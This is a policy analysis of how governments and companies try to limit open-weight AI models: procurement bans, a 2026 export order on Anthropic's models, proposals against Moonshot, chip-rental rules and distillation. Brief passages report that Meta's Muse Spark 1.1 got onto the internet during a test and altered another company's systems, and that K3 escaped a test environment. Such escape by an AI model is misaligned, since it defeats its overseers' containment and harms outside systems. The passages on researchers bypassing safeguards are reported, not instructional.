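Governments have had less trouble keeping DeepSeek off their own computers. In February 2025 Australia told its agencies to find and remove all DeepSeek products, and Belgium, the Netherlands and others soon restricted officials' use of the chatbot. According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), the annual US defence law of December 2025 required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Sharma adds that every limit Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government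 purchasing, partly because a ban on downloads might be unlawful.

These bans are easier to enforce because the government owns the machines and employs the people who use them. It can inspect laptops and discipline employees without going to court. It does not have to prove that DeepSeek broke any law, and it does not need cooperation from DeepSeek or China. The bans can also cover the weights, since a department can forbid its staff to install a model regardless of where they got it.

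Private companies sometimes follow government bans. Telstra and Optus, two Australian telecoms companies, banned DeepSeek from work devices after the government did, and Toyota did the same in Japan. A government can also make its contracts conditional on suppliers giving up the model.

Contractors are harder to check than laptops because a supplier might sell the Pentagon a product containing a modified DeepSeek model without knowing it. By September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on a Chinese model, according to a Stanford analysis that Christakis and Raj cite. Removing a model should at least be cheaper than removing Chinese telecoms equipment. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to replace that equipment in rural American networks, then had to provide another $3 billion, and the work was still unfinished after six years. Replacing a model usually means installing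 another file and testing the software again, unless the customer has built too much around the old one.

### What a developer stands to lose

European regulation of foreign companies usually relies on the value of the European market. A company that wants European customers accepts European rules, and may apply them everywhere to avoid running two versions of its product. OpenAI had paying customers in Italy when the country blocked ChatGPT in 2023. It changed the product within weeks, and Italy lifted the block.

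Cerqueira Da Costa argues that this incentive disappears when a developer gives its model away and has no European revenue or offices. Christakis and Raj likewise think DeepSeek could treat Western markets as optional because it had so many users elsewhere. But DeepSeek did make small concessions in Europe, which supports the more modest claim that the value of a market limits how much its regulators can demand. An order not to publish a model's weights would be a much larger demand, because the developer would have to give up users all over the world to satisfy one government.

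Other developers have more at stake. Sharma notes that Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to attract customers to its cloud business. A government that could restrict the cloud business would have some influence over the free models. Even then, the developer might prefer to leave the market. Meta declined to release some Llama models in the EU rather than meet its requirements, but Europeans could still download them from other sites.

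Such a departure would achieve very little for Country D. Data protection law protects the people who use a service, so a company that stops serving Italians can no longer misuse their data. But Heron's victims are not its users, and even if its developer left D's market and every official in D deleted the model, an attacker in another country could still use it to break into D's hospitals.

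## Kimi K3: proposals to punish the developer or the host

The United States has more ways to put pressure on an AI company than European regulators had with DeepSeek, because it can also restrict the company's exports and its purchases from Americans. In June 2026 it imposed an export control on Anthropic, and two of the strongest American models went offline worldwide almost immediately. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. American officials were still discussing a response in November.

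### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

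The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

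The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could also write that code, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model that the order did not cover. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, however, and its result concerns only the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

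On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction when comparable abilities are available elsewhere. But the government may also have lifted the order because it got what it wanted. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised officials early access to its most powerful models, along with staff and computing power to test them. Few of the measures in the earlier cases changed a company's behaviour so quickly.

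The order did harm abroad because it showed foreign customers that an American official could take away a model they relied on. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which no American official could switch off, and advertised it as a model that customers could run anywhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the order. Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight, so at most it changed the timing and marketing.

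### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The regulations let the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials call this notice an "is informed" letter.

The regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this legal basis as novel and uncertain, mainly because Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights.

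Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" it. In 2016 the department explained that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the underlying technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

The government could reply that answers do reveal something about a model, because a rival can collect many of them and train another model to imitate the first, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that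 some individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled product. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

The critics seem to have the better reading of the rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the court probably had little left to decide.

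Members of Congress also objected to how the department had made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. Four House members, two from each party, had already written to ask for the evidence and to find out whether open-weight models with the same abilities remained unrestricted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office).

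The department would have a stronger case if a company gave foreigners the weights themselves, which would probably be a release, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The department could therefore try to require a licence before an American company published a dangerous model. But the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, so the control might lapse once the weights were online. The essay suggests that Anthropic could have claimed this exemption for Fable 5. The exemption would fit Kimi K3 much better, because anyone can download K3, whereas Anthropic has never published Fable's weights.

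### Eleven days in July

The Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled its weights for release on 27 July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. It did much worse than the best closed models in the British and American hacking tests.

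For those eleven days, Moonshot alone controlled K3's weights, just as Anthropic controlled Fable's. The United States could not order Moonshot to withhold them, but it could threaten the company. Uren reports that a few days before the planned release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale distillation.

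Neither threat seems to have been about publishing the weights. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models that week even as it accused Moonshot of theft. Moonshot would still have faced the accusation of copying if it had cancelled the release. The K3 case therefore does not show whether a threat of sanctions can stop a company from publishing weights, because the United States apparently never demanded that Moonshot withhold them.

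### What each proposal would forbid

K3's launch revived several measures that the Trump administration had considered in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials have since discussed others. They differ a good deal in whom they would bind:

| Measure | What it would forbid or require | Who would have to obey | What it would leave legal |
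|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | No controlled American goods, software or technology for Moonshot without a licence | American exporters and foreign companies that resell American items | Downloading, hosting and using K3 |
| Treasury sanctions | No payments to Moonshot or other dealings with it | Americans and companies in the United States | Paying another host for K3, and perhaps downloading it |
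| Host liability | No hosting of Chinese models without a security guarantee and acceptance of liability | American hosting companies | Running K3 on private hardware or through a foreign host |
| Ban on business use | No use of Chinese models by companies | Companies operating in the United States | Private use, and any use abroad |
| Disclosure | Companies must say publicly which Chinese models they use | American companies | All use of K3 |

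Of the proposed punishments, adding Moonshot to the Entity List would affect K3 itself the least. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, explains that American suppliers need a licence to sell to a listed company and that such licences are hard to get. Axios describes a listing as cutting off "U.S. access" without a licence, but it is the listed company that loses access to American products. A listing doesn't stop Americans from using the company's products, so they could still download K3.

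A listing might still hinder Moonshot's next model if the company depends on American hardware or software that existing controls don't block. Banks and business partners might also avoid a listed company even where the law allowed them to deal with it.

Treasury sanctions would directly reduce Moonshot's income, because Americans could no longer pay to use K3 on its servers, though they could still pay a different host. The exemption for "informational materials" at issue in the TikTok case might protect free downloads. Legion Legaltech has already argued that the exemption protects access to Fable 5, and the argument would be stronger for a published file like K3's weights.

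The proposal for host liability would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. This would affect companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which both offered DeepSeek's R1. No host can be certain that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has no hidden weakness, so a cautious company would probably stop offering Chinese models. The proposal might also not cover repositories, depending on whether "hosting" included storing a file that customers run elsewhere.

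Host liability also seems designed for a different danger. It would compensate the host's customers if K3 leaked their data or let an intruder in. If someone used K3 to attack a hospital's network, the hospital would not be the host's customer, and the reported proposal doesn't clearly make the host liable to it. To protect the hospital, lawmakers would have to make hosts responsible for what customers do with the model, which would give hosts a reason to check who their customers are and watch for attacks.

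In July, Engadget reported, citing CNBC, that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI (Cooper 2026). Such a ban would go further than the other measures because it could cover copies on a company's own computers. The most likely legal basis is a 2019 executive order on foreign technology in American supply chains. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the 2019 order is a poor basis for the order to Anthropic because it was meant for imports. K3 is an import, so that objection would not apply. The Commerce Department has considered such restrictions, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But they would rest on the same emergency powers as sanctions, so the exemption for informational materials would again be an obstacle.

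By November the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would be one of them (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing (AsiaOne, 2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

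Disclosure would at least give the government a better idea of how many companies use these models. It would have little effect on attackers, because they would not post a notice.

### No listing for Moonshot

The United States does not appear to have listed or sanctioned Moonshot by early December 2026. Its treatment of DeepSeek suggests that it may want to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing. In 2025 a committee of several government departments approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. But in June 2026 Stan, citing Reuters, reported that the administration had held off on the listings for this reason.

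By mid-July the Commerce Department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites. In November it added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing the risk of chip smuggling. Moonshot was not among them. The seven now need a licence for every item the export regulations cover, and the department will normally refuse it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that one of them was a subsidiary of Alibaba.

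The listing shows that the government was willing to act against a Chinese company's subsidiary, at least when the subsidiary was outside China and the issue was chips. But the government had not punished any developer in China for publishing a model. Moonshot released the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, more than three months after Bessent's warning.

Anthropic, by contrast, had lost the right to serve foreign users on the day Lutnick's letter arrived. The government arguably had a weaker legal basis for acting against Anthropic than it would have for an Entity List entry, since it has added foreign companies to that list for decades. The difference was political, because Beijing could retaliate on Moonshot's behalf, as it did for Meng Wanzhou, and no foreign government was likely to do the same for Anthropic.

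### Arguments over a ban

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A lawmaker would have to decide whether to ban publishing K3, storing it, running it for others or using it. The law would also have to define K3. A small modification would be enough to get around a law that covered only Moonshot's original file, but if the law covered every model derived from K3, companies might break it without knowing where their software came from.

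Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a ban on dangerous models could work (*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). He argues that users generally need a repository such as Hugging Face to get a model, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it. American law can reach all of these. He accepts that some people would still find the model, but he expects a ban to push it underground, where it would be as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards. He points out that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws.

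Tony Peng, a journalist whom MacCarthy quotes, takes the opposite view. He argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop lawful companies and researchers from using them, but attackers abroad could still download the file. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* likewise suggests a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce.

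They are partly talking about different users. The Tornado Cash sanctions drove away most of the mixer's users, which supports MacCarthy's prediction about ordinary companies. But thieves, the kind of people a ban on K3 would be meant to stop, kept using it. A ban could still deter unskilled attackers, and others might pay more or leave a trail when looking for chips to run the model.

MacCarthy's comparison with child abuse images is less persuasive, because most countries ban those images, whereas K3 is legal in both China and the United States. He recognises this difficulty, saying that the real enforcement problem is offshore companies and customers beyond the reach of American law, and he proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers.

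Export controls cannot replace that cooperation. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still reduce the danger after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. The contrast between June and July supports this. Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint because every request had to pass through them. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* similarly distinguishes software that people can copy from models they can only use remotely. It adds that remote access may still be harder for regulators to control. In June, one letter was enough to cut off everyone, though separating foreigners from Americans was difficult.

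Technology companies mostly oppose broad restrictions. On 27 July, the day K3's weights were due, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against them in an open letter, according to Lawfare. Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft hosts such models and Meta has published its own. But broad restrictions would also hurt their customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models made up about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, up from less than 2% in late 2024. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try a cheap new model, so the share across all businesses may be much lower.

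Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* favours restrictions on Chinese models and cites K3's lack of guardrails among the reasons for concern. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also published by Just Security, proposes a middle course in which every model, whatever its country of origin, would have to pass the same safety tests before it could be sold in the United States. This would avoid punishing harmless models for being Chinese. However, tests of the published version would not reveal what a model could do after someone removed its safeguards, so testers would have to remove them too.

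### The cost to defenders

Uren argues that an outright ban on foreign open-weight models would not make sense, partly because security teams would lose a useful tool. In July, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models' safeguards had blocked its work. Using GLM-5.2 also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send details of the break-in to anyone else.

An Entity List entry for Z.ai would not have affected Hugging Face, which was using a file from the company and not exporting anything to it. Host liability would probably not have applied, since Hugging Face ran the model for itself. A ban on business use would have made the investigation illegal unless the law had an exception for security work. The exception would have to apply automatically, because a company responding to a break-in can't wait for a licence, and almost any company might need the exception.

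American developers could reduce this harm by giving defenders closed models with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But the June order cut off approved defenders' access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else's, and Axios reports that allied countries' cyber defences suffered. The order would not have stopped a defender from using its own copy of GLM-5.2.

One company's investigation is too little evidence to show whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it lacked the safeguards that blocked the closed models, which would also make it useful to an attacker.

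### A review without open weights

An executive order of 2 June 2026 also let developers of powerful models voluntarily give American officials up to 30 days' access to examine them before launch. The administration announced in early August that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but did not publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Kessler made the programme sound not entirely voluntary when he told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

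MacCarthy reports that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group, to prevent bans on Chinese models. He thinks the campaign went too far when it also spared open models from a safety review.

MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, it got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that this plan is no reason to exempt it from testing. According to security researchers, K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

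Critics usually object that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for instance by further training. That is true, but a closed developer can refuse the training request or cut off the customer. A better reason for the review is that reviewers could measure what a model can do without safeguards while one company still holds the weights. The exemption removes this check for the models whose problems would be hardest to correct if found after release.

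Including open-weight models in the voluntary American programme would mostly help with American developers such as Meta. Officials knew that a company in Beijing has no duty to join. "Restricting Chinese model use is an access and procurement fight," Hoefer told Axios in August, describing it as a separate negotiation.

MacCarthy wants Congress to make the review mandatory, extend it to open-weight models and require every developer to pass it before entering the American market. He thinks this would also give the United States more to offer in its talks with China on AI safety, which were due to begin in September. Access to the American market would be worth most to a company that sells access to its own model. Moonshot sells access to K3, but Americans can use the published weights without being its customers. To be effective, the law would have to bind American users and hosts as well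 as the developer.

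## Limits on rented chips and on copying American models

Moonshot will need large numbers of advanced chips to train a successor to Kimi K3. American officials also accuse it of training on answers copied from American models. The United States can't delete K3, but it has some control over the supply of both the chips and the answers, so it can try to slow down later models.

### Why chips are easier to control than files

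GLM-5 fits on an ordinary drive, and anyone can send a copy abroad in under two hours. The chips used to train such models are physical goods that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's best ones with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Nearly all of these chips contain American technology, so US export rules apply to them even abroad. A dealer in Singapore may therefore need an American licence to send a chip made in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. Dealers that ignore the rules risk losing their supply of chips, which could hurt them more than a fine that no foreign court would enforce.

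Large training sites are also hard to hide. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, in servers of eight that each draw about 10 kilowatts:

100,000 ÷ 8 × 10 kilowatts = 125,000 kilowatts, or 125 megawatts

Cooling adds to the power such a site needs, and nobody can build one without the local power company knowing. The developer also has to keep buying chips, because newer ones soon make the old ones uneconomic.

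If the company in Country A has already published Heron, the attack-writing model, losing its chips affects only its later models. Most countries in Country D's position also couldn't use this method without help from the United States or one of the few other countries that supply an essential part of the chip industry.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A supplier could therefore send chips to a data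 centre in Malaysia for a customer in Beijing to use over the internet.

Chinese companies took advantage of this. iFlytek, for example, could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips but could still rent access to them through third parties, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill had not become law when BIS acted in November.

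The White House has claimed that Moonshot used servers in Thailand. That alone would not prove a violation, because the law depended on who owned the chips. Suppliers already needed a licence to provide advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips stayed outside China. If Moonshot owned the Thai servers, its supplier should have had a licence. If Moonshot only rented time on someone else's servers, the 2009 opinion suggested that nobody needed one. BIS has since made several claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those claims contestable.

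### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced a rule on 16 November 2026 that regulates chip rentals by controlling the supply of hardware. It took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and servers if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies.

The rule applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. It also applies to a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, so Moonshot couldn't avoid it by renting through one in Singapore. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centres and chip exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

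If a data centre starts to serve a Chinese developer long after it bought its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to these companies have 90 days to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027 by a simple count of days. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". BIS is taking public comments until 19 January and could still change the rule.

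The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert them. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

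The following examples show how the two requirements fit together:

| Arrangement | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A German data centre gets 1,000 H200s to rent to a Beijing AI company | Yes |
| A German data centre gets 500 H200s to rent to a Beijing AI company | No, because this is below the threshold |
| A German data centre gets 1,000 H200s for a German company that runs a Chinese model | No |
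| A Malaysian company buys 1,000 H200s to serve Malaysian customers | Yes, because of where the chips are going |
| An American company sends 1,000 H200s to its own Malaysian data centre for American customers | No, but it involves monthly reports |

BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with penalties that include import restrictions, tighter limits on chip exports and a lower status in the American export control system. No country in the earlier cases faced such a direct threat for failing to help. The threat could work on Malaysia or Thailand, which want both American chips and access to the American market, but China has been under most of these penalties for years.

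In the same document, BIS removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. That classification exempted published weights, and the government never enforced the wider rule it belonged to, so its removal changes little in practice. But the removal makes the United States rely even more on controlling hardware.

### What the threshold allows

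"Significant" computing power means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre would reach the same total with about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. BIS counts chips in different buildings together if a network lets them work as one, so a developer can't stay under the total by splitting a training run between two sites. It could still run separate experiments at several unconnected sites.

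A developer with 760 chips could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, in about five months. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. Spread over 760 chips, that is about 3,700 hours. A model that needed 10²⁶ calculations, about 30 times as many as V3, would take more than 12 years. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips to repeat the work behind a leading model of early 2025, but not enough to train a much larger one in a reasonable time.

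The threshold also affects companies that run models for customers. The earlier estimate was that a host would need 800 H200s to serve GLM-5 to 10,000 people at once, which is slightly above the threshold. If Z.ai rented those chips in Malaysia, the data centre would need a licence. A Malaysian company that served the same model for its own business would not need one, except to import new chips.

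BIS based the rule on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets, regardless of what the model can do or whether the developer plans to publish it. The rule therefore has no effect on a criminal who rents eight chips for an afternoon.

### Megaspeed

On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* reports that the six companies listed with it were Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise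 Solutions and five Megaspeed affiliates.

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not allege that any of them had already diverted a chip. No criminal charges against Megaspeed were known at the time. The company has said that reports about its chip business lack verifiable evidence, and Alibaba has said that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

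A risk-based standard lets the government act without proving a crime, but the government still took a long time to act. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, 17 months before the listing. President Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

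Southeast Asian governments helped the United States. Singapore's police joined American agents in inspecting Megaspeed in June 2025. The day after the listing, Malaysia said it would advise every data centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Russia gave Western governments no such help against Aeza or Media Land.

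Listed companies could still avoid the restrictions by setting up new subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one. On 1 November, after trade talks with China, the White House announced a one-year suspension of this rule, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS has to list each new subsidiary by name, and Aeza's move to Hypercore showed how quickly a company can set one up.

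### Early reports of delays

Chinese developers may already be short of computing power. Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that Z.ai had delayed a model. It also reported that Moonshot was likely to take twelve months between major releases instead of six, and was looking for capacity in Europe. Outsiders can't yet check these early forecasts, and developers might exaggerate the harm to get the rule relaxed or play it down to reassure investors.

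European data centres can get chips more easily than data centres in the five countries that need a licence for every shipment. But they would still need a licence to give Moonshot more computing power than the threshold allows.

A longer interval between releases could delay the public release of dangerous abilities. Suppose Moonshot becomes able to build a model with a dangerous new ability at a random moment between two releases, and the ability reaches the public with the next one. The average wait is three months if releases are six months apart and six months if they are twelve months apart. Doubling the interval therefore delays the ability by three months on average.

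However, Moonshot is not the only company that publishes strong models. Suppose that three developers become able to build the model at the same moment, and that their release dates are unrelated. The public has to wait only for whichever release comes first:

| Developers | Time between releases | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot alone | 6 months | 3 months |
| Moonshot alone | 12 months | 6 months |
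| Three developers | 6 months each | 1.5 months |
| Three developers | 12 months for Moonshot, 6 for the others | 1.75 months |
| Three developers | 12 months each | 3 months |

Slowing down only Moonshot adds about a week of delay, compared with a month and a half for slowing down all three developers. This supports a rule that covers every Chinese developer, like the one BIS chose, over a punishment for Moonshot alone. It also means that an American or European developer could cancel most of the delay by publishing a comparable model.

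The example leaves out three other factors. Developers publish smaller updates between major releases, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 100 days after K3's weights. A chip shortage would probably also delay when a developer could first build the model, making the real delay longer. A developer with a dangerous model ready might publish it early.

Even a few months can be useful if defenders are ready to use them, as those with early access to Claude Mythos Preview were.

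### Copying a model through its answers

Developers who are short of chips can partly compensate through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. They can also have the stronger model grade their model's attempts, then use the grades for further training. Both methods require access to the stronger model but not to its weights.

An experiment by DeepSeek shows how well copying a larger model can work. In its January 2025 report on R1, the company tried two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition after learning by trial and error, and 72.6% when trained instead on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but the method for copying a rival's is the same.

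In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of copying Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress the same month.

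Moonshot has denied the White House's accusation that it copied American models on a large scale. Anthropic's figures can't settle that dispute, because they date from five months before K3 came out and don't show what Moonshot did with the answers. Anthropic also competes with these companies, supports tighter chip controls, and published totals rather than the underlying records. Still, the figures are specific, and ordinary customers seem unlikely to need thousands of false accounts.

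Some researchers think distillation matters less than the accusations suggest. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has worked on open models, argued in February 2026 that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference, though he took the larger numbers more seriously. He also pointed out that developers increasingly improve their models through trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power and can't be replaced by another model's answers.

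DeepSeek's experiment partly supports both sides. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges are about four times the number of examples that greatly improved the smaller model, so the amount is not trivial. But that model was learning from a much stronger one. A developer whose own model is nearly as good as Claude has less to learn from Claude's answers and can't easily overtake Claude by imitating it. Distillation probably helps Chinese developers catch up faster, but it probably doesn't explain most of their progress.

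### Barriers to copying

A closed model's developer can enforce its own rules against distillation because every question goes through its servers. Anthropic says it has built systems that recognise suspicious patterns of questions, tightened checks on the kinds of accounts that copiers used, and begun sharing information with other AI companies and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning and requires some business customers to verify their identity before using certain models.

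Copiers can respond by using resellers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Bulletproof hosts similarly hide abusive customers among lawful ones. Stricter checks would catch more copying but would also burden honest customers, especially small companies and researchers who send unusual sets of questions.

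The barriers protect only models that remain closed. Anyone with enough chips can download a strong open-weight model and collect as many answers from it as they like, and no provider can stop them by banning an account. As open models improve, developers have less reason to risk copying closed ones, although training on closed models' answers still works better.

### Ways around the chip controls

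Smuggling has been a problem since the controls began. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for more than 180 data centres at the new threshold. These estimates are very uncertain, but even the lowest is more than the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. The remote-access rule could increase smuggling, because companies that can no longer rent chips may try harder to buy them.

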